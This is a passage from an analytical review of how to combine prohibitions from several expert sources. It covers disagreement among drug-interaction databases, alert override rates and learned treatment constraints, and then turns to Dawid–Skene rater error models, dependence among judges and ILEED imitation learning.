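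*A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers six common antidepressants. Micromedex rated more than 92 per cent of its entries for each drug severe, while the other four checkers rated most of theirs lower. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (Phan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of four databases for the herbal medicines that patients in Vietnam were taking. Of the 120 risky herb-drug pairs found, 104 were in only one database.

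| Comparison | Lists | In at least one list | In every list | Top severity in at least one list | Top severity in every list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coumau and colleagues | 3 | 2,496 | 13.2% | 275 | 12 |
| Hecker and colleagues | 3 | 1,684 | 18.9% | 336 | 6 |
| Xu and colleagues, per antidepressant | 5 | 1,084 to 1,206 | 12% to 20% | 448 to 565 | 6 to 24 |
| Phan and colleagues | 4 | 120 | 1.7% | At most 12 | 0 |

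None of these studies had a correct list to compare the databases with, so they measure disagreement rather than error. The 263 high-risk ratings that the Swiss intersection would drop probably include both false prohibitions and real dangers. The databases' ratings are also not independent, since their editors read much of the same literature.

### Why the lists differ

Lists of drug interactions disagree partly because they cover different drugs. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the British National Formulary, the French medicines agency's Thesaurus and Micromedex, which is widely used in the United States. Only 5.7 per cent of the 121,351 interacting pairs were in all three, but Micromedex covers about twice as many drugs as either of the others. Among the 690 drugs that all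 three cover, the share was 15.6 per cent, and 56 per cent of the pairs were still in only one list.

Figures like these leave out the pairs that no list mentions. The 690 drugs form 237,705 possible pairs. All three lists omit about 193,000 of these and include about 7,000, so they treat 84 per cent of the pairs alike. This agreement is more reassuring if the editors judged the omitted pairs harmless than if they never looked at them.

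MediQ does have separate labels for "no known interaction" and for pairs its staff have not assessed. Hecker and colleagues treated both as no interaction, for simplicity, and Coumau and colleagues counted unassessed pairs as low-risk. This is the same mistake as counting clinician A's blank entry for action 4 as permission. The gaps in database coverage can be large. In the Vietnamese study, 135 of the 320 patients who used herbal medicines took at least one plant that none of the four databases covered.

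Sometimes a database even omits a combination because it is too dangerous for anyone to try. Doctors should not normally give a patient two anticoagulants of the same class together. MediQ lists these combinations, but Pharmavista leaves them out because its editors consider them clinically implausible. Intersecting the two lists would therefore drop a prohibition that both sets of editors probably agree on.

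Standards of evidence differ too. When the mechanism of an interaction is unclear, Pharmavista tends to rate it severe as a precaution, while Lexi-Interact reserves its top rating for threats to life. The editors may also rely on different studies of how strongly one drug slows the breakdown of another. Dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug, is rated high-risk in Pharmavista, moderate in Lexi-Interact and low-risk in MediQ. Some ratings apply to a whole class of drugs by default, although drugs in the same class may behave differently.

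The severity scales are also hard to translate. The three Swiss databases use four, five and six levels, and Coumau and colleagues acknowledge that reducing them to three may have created some of the mismatches. The British and French lists grade different things, since "severe" in the British list describes the harm that could result, while "contraindicated" in the French list is an instruction to the doctor. About 25 per cent of the British entries are severe and about 8 per cent of the French ones are contraindicated, but this doesn't prove that British editors are three times as cautious. Before a hospital merges two such lists, it needs to decide which level on each scale counts as a prohibition.

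Finally, the publishers update their lists at different times. The checkers in the antidepressant study are updated weekly, monthly or quarterly, and Kontsioti and colleagues compared 2018 versions of two lists with a 2019 version of the third. Some apparent conflicts may exist only because one publisher read a new study first.

### What prescribers do with a long list

Most hospital software treats a listed drug interaction as a warning that the prescriber can override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that prescribers override 79.8 per cent of interaction alerts. Another meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 studies and estimated 90 per cent. The rate was high even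 where hospitals had already cut the number of alerts considerably.

Many overrides are correct, but it is hard to tell how many. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that reviewers judged from 0 to 95 per cent of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, depending on the study. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed closely, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the wide range probably comes from differences in the alerts, the hospitals and the criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined American primary care practices and found that 68.2 per cent of 496 overrides were appropriate. The researchers had sampled the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the share among all prescribers could differ.

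Prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts suggest that many recognise the risk of a drug combination but don't think it should be banned. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason was that they would monitor the patient (33 per cent), followed by adjusting the dose (27 per cent). A rule that permits the combination under supervision would fit these cases better than a prohibition. However, O'Sullivan and colleagues caution that reasons such as "will monitor" reveal little about alert fatigue, and a prescriber who selects one from a menu may not follow through.

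An accurate alert can also be useless. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one customised system had correct content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that, over time, false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the warnings that matter.

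This weakens the main argument for the union, which is that it misses almost no dangers. Suppose a long list covers every dangerous combination, but prescribers habitually override 90 per cent of its alerts without reading them. It prevents 10 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions. A shorter list that covers only 80 per cent of the dangers prevents four times as many if prescribers heed half of its alerts. These figures are invented, and real prescribers do read some alerts, but the example shows how false prohibitions can lead to missed dangers when people can ignore the rules.

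It is unclear whether interaction alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14 per cent lower with alerts, but the uncertainty ranged from a 44 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase. Deaths were too rare to support a conclusion.

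Stricter alerts stopped more of the prescriptions they flagged in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent, warnings 54.2 per cent and reminders 1 per cent. The figures cover all kinds of prescribing problem, and the hospital did not assign the alert levels at random, so strictness may not explain the whole difference. A learned system that refuses forbidden actions would resemble the mandatory level. Alert fatigue would not affect it, but no prescriber would be there to correct its false prohibitions. Enforcing a list of rules as hard constraints could therefore be dangerous even if the same list is tolerable as warnings.

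### Short lists agreed by a panel

A hospital can ask experts to review the entries instead of counting votes between databases. A Dutch team did this for intensive care, where patients receive many drugs at once and staff watch them closely. According to NEJM Clinician, a panel of intensive care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62 per cent of the potential interaction alerts clinically relevant. The team then tested software that gave alerts only for high-risk combinations in a trial with 9,887 patients. Nine intensive care units switched to the software one after another in random order.

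The average number of high-risk combinations patients received fell from 35.6 per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch to 26.2 afterwards. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a reduction of 12 per cent, with a margin from 5 to 18 per cent. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that staff monitored patients better when a risky combination was unavoidable, and that intensive care stays became shorter.

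This trial is the best evidence here for a short list, though it does not isolate the effect of shortening a longer one. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. For the other four, the trial compared a short list with no list, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all.

According to Medical Xpress (2024), the team published its results as a list of high-risk combinations that need alerts and a list of low-risk combinations that don't. The second list is useful for merging because it lets another hospital see that experts considered a combination and decided against an alert, rather than overlooked it. A panel reviewing rules learned from demonstrations could keep the same two lists, plus a third for actions that no expert had the opportunity to take.

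### When rules clash in one patient

Long lists are hardest to follow for patients with several diseases, because each treatment brings its own prohibitions. Among Hecker and colleagues' patients, 35.2 per cent were taking at least one drug combination that at least one database rated severe, and the risk rose with the number of drugs and other illnesses. Fifteen patients took baclofen, a muscle relaxant, with ibuprofen. Stockley's rates this combination severe, MediQ rates it mild, and Drugs.com does not list it. If the hospital enforced the union of the databases' bans, these patients would have to give up one of the two drugs because of Stockley's rating alone.

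Enforcing even a single well-known prohibition can cause harm if it leaves no room for urgent treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the anticoagulant warfarin together with a common antibiotic, and that delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. The rule against the combination conflicted with the duty to treat, and the software could not resolve the conflict.

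One solution is to replace the ban with a condition and an alternative. Coumau and colleagues describe such a rule for the newer anticoagulants, which act directly on clotting proteins. If a second drug doubles the amount of anticoagulant in the body, or reduces it by at least 20 per cent, the doctor should consider switching the patient to an older type. The patient can then keep taking the second drug and still be protected against clots. To reduce conflicts between databases, Coumau and colleagues recommend a common severity scale, ratings for each drug instead of each class, and expert panels to combine evidence from several databases.

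A numerical threshold needs conditions as well. Many systems alert prescribers when a patient's kidney function falls below a fixed level, such as 50 millilitres per minute for metformin, a diabetes drug for which Lim and colleagues found differing practices. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers examined 289 cases in which prescribers had overridden kidney alerts and judged 85 of the overrides appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had only dipped or fluctuated below the limit. Two clinicians could therefore agree on a limit of 50 and still act differently, because one reacts to a single low reading and the other waits for a second. Averaging their thresholds would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how long the reading must stay low.

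### Constraints learned from hospital records

Fang and colleagues hoped to learn conditions of this kind from the records of sepsis patients in intensive care. Their learner uses the patient's treatment history as well as the current state, because physicians often treat two patients with the same readings differently. It describes each four-hour period by 48 indicators, such as blood pressure and lactate, and by the doses of fluid and vasopressor.

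The learner cannot experiment on patients, so, like Zhang and colleagues' method, it uses a trained model to generate treatment courses intended to earn more reward than the physicians achieved. The reward mainly reflects improvement in a score for organ failure. The learner trains a cost function to be high on these courses and low on the physicians' records, and then trains a treatment policy to earn reward while limiting the cost.

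The inferred cost rises with organ failure and lactate, and patients with higher costs died more often. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But very ill patients are more likely to die whatever the physician does, so the cost may partly measure how ill they are.

The policy's largest vasopressor dose was 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, near the bottom of the typical range, while physicians sometimes exceeded 0.75. That maximum would rule out much ordinary treatment, although Fang and colleagues say the policy is not overly conservative. It is less extreme than the policy they trained with a handwritten limit, which gave practically no vasopressor. The method was supposed to adapt its limits to each patient, but it seems to have learned a low limit for everyone.

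To estimate whether the policy would save lives, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had survived and died. They selected the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's recommendations and calculated the percentage who had survived. For a policy unrelated to survival, this would be about 50 per cent.

| Policy | Survivors among the closest half, both drugs combined |
|---|---|
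| Earlier learned policy, no constraint | 51.15% |
| New model, no constraint | 58.90% |
| New model, handwritten constraint | 57.80% |
| New model, inferred constraint | 60.00% |

The inferred constraint accounts for only 1.1 of the 8.85 points gained over the earlier policy, and the new model accounts for the rest. Results varied by about 1.5 points between runs, more than the constraint's contribution. The measure also favours low doses, because physicians give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. A policy that recommends little of the drug will therefore tend to match the doses survivors received, whether or not it would have helped the patients who died.

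The policy's low maximum dose is hard to reconcile with another published result. Fang and colleagues report a typical difference of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the physicians', compared with 0.32 for a policy that gives none. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 can differ from the physicians by at most 0.11 more than the zero-dose policy does, or 0.43 in total. The two results must therefore come from different policies, patients or units.

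The method does not distinguish between clinicians. None of the 48 indicators identifies the physician, and the learner treats all the records as coming from one expert who obeys every constraint and earns the highest possible reward. Fang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. If one physician never gave more than 0.75 and another exceeded that dose for one patient in twenty, the learner would treat them as a single expert who occasionally gave high doses. Comparing physicians, as Lim and colleagues compared practices, would require records of who made each decision.

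## Estimating each expert's error rates from agreement with the others

The earlier examples set vote thresholds by assuming that all experts had the same known error rates. In a real hospital, clinicians differ in accuracy, and nobody has a list of correct prohibitions to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without such a list. Their method needs only the experts' verdicts, while some others judge skill from the quality of the demonstrations. If two experts rarely contradict each other and both often contradict a third, the third is probably making most of the mistakes.

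*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains why the method needs at least three raters. Two raters who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. If the total number of items is fixed, the number of items with each combination gives only three free counts, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each rater, and the share of items for which the correct answer is yes. Three raters give seven free counts and seven unknowns, which is just enough. A fourth rater adds eight free counts and only two unknowns, so the analyst can use the surplus to test whether the model fits.

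### A hidden answer for every item

The model assumes that every item has one correct answer, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each possible answer for each possible truth. Write θ_j(l | k) for the probability that rater j answers l when the correct answer is k, and π_k for the share of items whose correct answer is k. If the raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, the probability of all the recorded ratings is

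product over items i of [ sum over answers k of π_k × product over raters j of θ_j(y_ij | k) ],

where y_ij is the rating that rater j gave to item i. The formula adds up the possible answers because any of them could be the correct one.

Dawid and Skene looked for the values of π and θ that make this probability as high as possible. They used the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters. A common way to begin is to treat the majority's answer to each item as correct, which gives rough error rates. The algorithm then calculates the probability that k is the correct answer to item i:

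T_i(k) = [π_k × product over raters j of θ_j(y_ij | k)] / [the same expression summed over all possible answers].

Next it updates the error rates, using these probabilities as fractional counts:

π_k = average of T_i(k) over all items

θ_j(l | k) = [sum of T_i(k) over the items that j rated l] / [sum of T_i(k) over all the items that j rated].

An item with a 60 per cent chance of being a 2 counts as six-tenths of a 2 in every rater's matrix. The algorithm repeats both calculations until the figures stop changing.

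### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

In Dawid and Skene's own example, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for an operation on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalysed the data with a Bayesian version of the model. This version starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60 per cent of the time, and it gives a range for each estimate.

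All five anaesthetists appeared fairly accurate, and most of their wrong ratings were off by a single point. When the correct rating was 1, the anaesthetist who rated every patient three times gave a 1 about 86 per cent of the time, with a 90 per cent interval from 79 to 93. The model left almost no doubt about the correct rating for 40 of the 45 patients. One of the other five patients had a 60 per cent chance of being a 2 and a 40 per cent chance of being a 1.

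Parts of these matrices rest on very little data. The model estimates 63 numbers from 315 ratings, and the most probable correct rating was 3 for only five patients and 4 for only one. The estimates of how each anaesthetist rates a true 4 therefore come mostly from the starting assumption, which Pullin and colleagues weighted as about eight imaginary ratings. Walter and Irwig also expected the original estimates to be unstable, and note that Dawid and Skene tested this by leaving out some raters or patients. No such test would reveal errors that all the anaesthetists shared. All five read the same forms, so a form that omitted something important could have misled all of them, in which case the model would have counted their agreement as accuracy.

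### From ratings to prohibitions

For prohibitions, each item in the model is an action whose correct label is "dangerous" or "harmless". A clinician who had real opportunities to take the action but avoided it votes to forbid it, and one who took it votes to allow it. A clinician who never had the opportunity casts no vote, so the product has no factor for that clinician.

Each clinician should get one vote per action, not one per occasion, because repeated choices can share a cause. A's 20 refusals of action 3 all come from the same rule or habit. Suppose A avoids 90 per cent of dangerous actions and 40 per cent of harmless ones. Counting the 20 refusals as independent votes would multiply the odds that action 3 is dangerous by about 11 million, whereas a single vote multiplies them by 2.25.

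Suppose also that B and C each avoid 70 per cent of dangerous actions and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that 30 per cent of all actions are dangerous. If A alone avoids an action, the two possible labels have these weights:

dangerous: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0243

harmless: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2268

The probability that the action is dangerous is 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.2268), or about 0.10. If B and C avoid an action that A uses, the weights are 0.0147 and 0.0042, and the probability is about 0.78. The same calculation covers every combination:

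| Who avoids the action | Probability that it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% |
| A only | 10% |
| B only, or C only | 14% |
| A and either B or C | 69% |
| B and C | 78% |
| All three | 98% |

A majority vote would always pick the more probable label here, so the weights matter only when one mistake is worse than the other. If a missed danger is eight times as bad as a false prohibition, the hospital should forbid any action with more than one chance in nine of being dangerous. It should then forbid an action that only B avoids and allow one that only A avoids, which no vote threshold can do.

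### Two error rates instead of one score

Overall, A is right about 69 per cent of these actions and B about 84 per cent. A system that used only these scores would give an expert's refusal to take an action the same weight as a decision to take it, but the separate error rates show that the two should count very differently. A avoids so many harmless actions that a refusal raises the odds of danger only 2.25 times, whereas A's use of an action cuts them to a sixth. So if a very cautious clinician is willing to do something, that is good evidence that it is safe. B's refusals are stronger evidence than B's uses, since a refusal raises the odds of danger sevenfold and a use cuts them to a third.

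Medical tests differ in the same way. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, gives the example of mammograms, which catch most breast cancers but raise many false alarms, and needle biopsies, which miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. Pullin and colleagues found a similar contrast among five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. Four were highly accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones. The fifth dentist alone reported decay in 789 teeth, the fourth alone in 43, and the third alone in 23. A union of the dentists' verdicts would treat all of those teeth as decayed.

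Overall accuracy is most misleading when dangers are rare. Walter and Irwig describe three experienced radiologists who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4 per cent of the men had it. One radiologist missed about 36 per cent of those cases and still classified 95 per cent of the men correctly, about the same percentage as someone who never reported thickening would have.

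Measuring the radiologists against the majority verdict would have understated how many cases they missed. By that standard, the same radiologist missed only 25 per cent of cases, and the other two missed about 15 per cent instead of 24 per cent. When at least two of the three miss a case, the majority verdict is negative, so their misses are not counted as errors. A hospital that scored its clinicians by how often they matched the majority's prohibitions would underestimate missed dangers in the same way.

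*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) provides some direct evidence that separate error rates improve the final labels. In its simulation, each item received three, five or seven votes. Weighting each annotator by a single reliability score hardly improved on a plain majority vote, while the Dawid–Skene model beat the majority by six to seven percentage points. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern similar to that of experts who overlook more dangers than they report falsely. However, the simulated votes were independent, as the model requires, and clinicians' judgments may not be.

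### How much it gains over a majority vote

With real annotators, the gains are smaller and less regular. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six datasets with known correct labels. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false labels. The spread is the standard deviation of the annotators' individual accuracy.

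| What people labelled | Labels per item | Spread in accuracy (points) | F1, majority vote | F1, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 24 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 17 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 15 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 12 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Everyday images (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 6 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Everyday images (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

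The gain is roughly larger where the annotators differ more in skill. It is largest for music, where some annotators were far better than others, and it disappears for everyday images, where they were all about equally good. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because weighting annotators doesn't help when they all deserve the same weight. Wullschleger and colleagues also replaced the labels of up to half the annotators in the animal dataset with random ones, and the models' advantage over the majority grew as more annotators were replaced.

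Experienced clinicians may resemble the image annotators more than the music ones. Individual physicians' overall strictness accounted for little of the disagreement in the HealthBench data. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) defends simple majority voting on these grounds, citing earlier studies in which majority voting outperformed the Dawid–Skene model with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. However, prohibitions inferred from demonstrations reflect habits and preferences as well as judgements, so clinicians' inferred lists could vary in accuracy much more than the clinicians do. None of these comparisons tested that, because the annotators answered questions directly.

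### Too few shared actions

An expert's error rates can be estimated only from actions on which other experts have also voted, and a hospital may have few of those. Suppose the records of A, B and C overlap on four actions. All three avoid the first, only A avoids the second, only B and C avoid the third, and nobody avoids the fourth. With the error rates above, the four actions' probabilities of being dangerous add up to 1.86. The two actions that A avoided contribute 1.08 of that total, so A's estimated rate of avoiding dangerous actions falls from 90 to 58 per cent. The rate for B and C rises from 70 to 94 per cent.

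After this single update, the probability that A's lone refusal marks a real danger drops from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the algorithm keeps running, it eventually rates B and C as perfect and A's verdicts as no better than a coin toss, based only on B and C having agreed four times.

Pullin and colleagues note that the EM algorithm often ends with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's paper. This is a serious fault for safety rules, because if the model estimates that B never misses a danger, it treats any action B uses as certainly harmless, whatever A and C do. The imaginary ratings in the Bayesian version prevent such extremes. A hierarchical version also pulls each expert's rates towards the group's average, so they move away from it only with enough evidence. That seems the better choice for a hospital where many clinicians have short records.

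Even a large dataset may contain few informative cases. By the model's estimate, only about 91 of the 1,692 X-rays were of men with thickening, and the standard errors of the three miss rates ranged from 11 to 17 percentage points. If the men's true condition had been known, the standard error of the most accurate radiologist's miss rate would have been about 4 points instead of 11, so not knowing it reduced precision as much as discarding five out of six cases would have.

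Severity grades would make the shortage worse. The Dawid–Skene model ignores the order of a scale, so with K grades it has to estimate K × (K − 1) probabilities for each rater, or 30 for a six-grade scale compared with two for a yes-or-no verdict. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining ratings from AI judges, uses the order and needs only K per rater.

### Experts who copy each other

More data will not help if the experts copy each other. Suppose C trained under B and always does what B does. The model treats their errors as independent, so their perfect agreement fits only if neither makes mistakes. It would estimate that B and C avoid every dangerous action and no harmless ones, when the true rates are 70 and 10 per cent. Using B's choices as the standard, it would then estimate that A avoids 78 per cent of dangerous actions and 46 per cent of harmless ones, when the true rates are 90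 and 40 per cent.

If B and C avoid an action that A uses, the true probability of danger is 33 per cent, because their two votes count as only one opinion, but the model would estimate it at 100 per cent.

Real cases are less extreme and harder to spot. One of the three radiologists had higher rates of both kinds of error than the other two. Walter and Irwig point out that this radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, or that the other two may have shared the same errors. With only three raters, estimating the error rates uses all the counts, so none are left to test which explanation is right.

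In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) used six language models as judges and measured how much ignoring their shared errors worsens the combined labels. Their most flexible method estimates which judges tend to vote together and lets that pattern depend on the correct answer.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Weighted vote, allowing for shared errors |
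|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is the summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Weighting the judges added one to three points, and allowing for shared errors added another seven or eight. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges it has, even if every judge is better than chance. Doctors share errors too, as the 101 radiologists' mammogram readings showed.

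These results came from the largest training samples, 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. Allowing for shared errors also helped with smaller samples, once the numbers of items and judges passed a modest threshold. A hospital with few shared actions might fall below that threshold. A less demanding precaution, which Balasubramanian and colleagues also recommend, is to check whether some pairs of raters agree more often than the fitted model predicts. A hospital with at least four clinicians could run this check and count such a pair as one vote.

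### Hard cases and correct minorities

An expert may also look unreliable because of the cases they see. A model called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, addresses this by giving each item its own level of difficulty:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness)).

A clinician with an ability of 2 is right 95 per cent of the time on cases with an easiness of 1.5, but only 62 per cent of the time when easiness is 0.25. A colleague with half that ability who sees only the easy cases is right 82 per cent of the time, so a comparison that ignored difficulty would rank the weaker clinician higher. However, difficulty is hard to estimate when each item has only a few votes. Wullschleger and colleagues found that their models recovered annotators' ability more reliably than items' difficulty.

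No adjustment of this kind protects an expert who is right when most others are wrong. The model fits the votes equally well if "dangerous" and "harmless" swap places and every expert's error rates swap with them. Software usually chooses between the two versions by starting from the majority's verdicts or by assuming that most raters do better than chance. Suppose one clinician has read about a newly discovered drug interaction and the others haven't. The model will probably treat that clinician's refusal as a false prohibition and then give less weight to the clinician's other refusals. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be biased against people with valid minority views.

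In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, about four in five in a majority group and the rest in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. On some items, the correct answer differed between the two groups. As these items became more common, the Dawid–Skene model, majority voting and three similar methods remained accurate about the majority's answers but got more of the minority's wrong.

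The NUTMEG model estimates a separate correct answer for each group and how often each annotator answers carelessly. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that allows one answer per item. It was still less accurate for the minority, mainly because of sparse data. With five randomly chosen annotators, about a third of items would have no label from the minority. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, which for prohibitions would mean inferring different rules for experts who follow the same one.

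### Action 3 again

Expert A avoided action 3 on all 20 occasions, while B and C used it often. At the error rates above, the model gives a 10 per cent probability that the action is dangerous and B and C are both wrong, and a 90 per cent probability that it is harmless and A is wrong. The model cannot represent the possibility that none of the three experts is wrong.

Yet all three may have good reasons. Suppose action 3 is giving a drug that relieves pain quickly but causes serious bleeding in one patient in 500, and all three clinicians agree on these facts. A thinks faster relief doesn't justify the risk, and B and C think it does. More data about the drug would not show that any of them had made a mistake.

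Treating A's position as an error also distorts the verdicts on other actions. Suppose that A, like B and C, avoids 10 per cent of harmless actions on factual grounds, but that principled refusals like this one raise A's overall rate to 40 per cent. When A alone avoids an action because A believes it is dangerous, the probability of danger is then 30 per cent. The model estimates 10 per cent because it counts A's principled refusals as false alarms. If a missed danger is eight times as bad as a false prohibition, the hospital would allow an action that it should forbid.

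Giving A a separate set of correct answers, as NUTMEG does for groups, would not work with these three clinicians. A would be a group of one, so there would be nobody in the group to compare A with to find which of A's refusals were mistakes. The hospital could instead leave out action 3 and estimate error rates only from actions whose danger is a factual question. It would then need another way to decide whether to allow action 3.

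## Estimating skill from the demonstrations themselves

The Dawid–Skene model reduces each clinician's record to one verdict per action, so it has little data to use when few clinicians faced the same actions. But a demonstration in which a clinician looks after a patient for a week contains hundreds of choices, most of them unrelated to a disputed prohibition. If those choices show which clinicians are skilled, a hospital could give their prohibitions more weight.

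Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrators, has several ways of estimating their skill from the demonstrations themselves. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, copies every demonstrator equally, so it also learns the weakest demonstrators' mistakes.

### One policy and a skill level for each demonstrator

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method called ILEED. It needs to know who gave each demonstration, but not how good they are. It assumes that there is one best policy, π*, and that each demonstrator follows it part of the time and otherwise picks an action at random:

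P(demonstrator i takes action a in state s) = ρ × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

The skill level ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by state, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. ILEED describes each state by how much each of several unnamed abilities matters there, and each demonstrator by how strong they are in each. It multiplies the two descriptions item by item, adds up the results and converts the total to ρ. Training adjusts the policy and both descriptions together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

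Suppose there are four possible actions and the best policy always takes the same one. A demonstrator with a skill of 0.8 takes it 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. A demonstrator with a skill of 0.2 takes it 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. If the skilled demonstrator chooses one action and two unskilled ones both choose another, these choices are about four times as likely if the skilled demonstrator is right as if the other two are. If ILEED sets everyone's skill to 1, it becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

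The best policy and the skill levels can be hard to separate. A policy that strongly favors one action, but that everyone follows badly, may produce the same records as a policy that weakly favors that action and that everyone follows perfectly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique only under certain conditions, including that the learner already has the correct description of each state.

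### Grids, a robot arm and chess

ILEED earned more reward than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average and up to 60 per cent. In one simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. With one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, and behavioural cloning scored 0.18. But when all ten demonstrators were competent, cloning scored only 0.63, compared with 0.94 for ILEED. Much of ILEED's advantage on this grid must therefore have come from something other than telling good demonstrators from bad ones.

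The robot data raise a similar doubt. Six people had operated an arm that picks up a square nut and places it on a rod, and the dataset grades two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with a version of behavioural cloning that has a memory:

| Training data | Demonstrations | ILEED's gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One grade of operator | 100 | 6.7 to 8.0 |
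| Two grades | 200 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| All three grades | 300 | 0 |

Skill varied most in the full dataset, so estimating it should have helped most there, but the gain was zero. Perhaps ILEED mainly helps when data are scarce, though it is hard to be sure with only three training runs for each result.

Beliaev and colleagues tested the skill estimates directly on chess. They divided online players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED each group's endgames with only kings and pawns, but not the rules of chess. The estimated skills rose with the ratings, but only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, so using them to weight the players' judgements would make almost no difference.

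In these three experiments, ILEED assigned each demonstrator a single skill level, because letting skill vary by state did not improve the results. Letting it vary did help in a fourth experiment, in which an agent had to unlock a door, get past lava and cross an empty room. Each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44, while ILEED combined their strengths and reached 0.70. A hospital's specialists might complement each other in the same way.

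### When poor choices are consistent

The simulated demonstrators made random mistakes, as ILEED's formula assumes, but people's mistakes are often consistent. Suppose three delivery drivers each pass the same stop sign 20 times, and each time can either stop or roll through. Two always roll through, and the third always stops. Under ILEED, the best explanation is that rolling through is correct, the first two drivers have a skill of 1, and the third has a skill of 0. This fits the records about a million times better than the reverse, in which stopping is correct and the skills are swapped.

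A driver with a skill of 0 would choose at random and so would stop 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. That should be a strong hint that the third driver is following a rule, but the formula can only describe a demonstrator who follows the shared policy or acts at random, not one who consistently follows a different policy.

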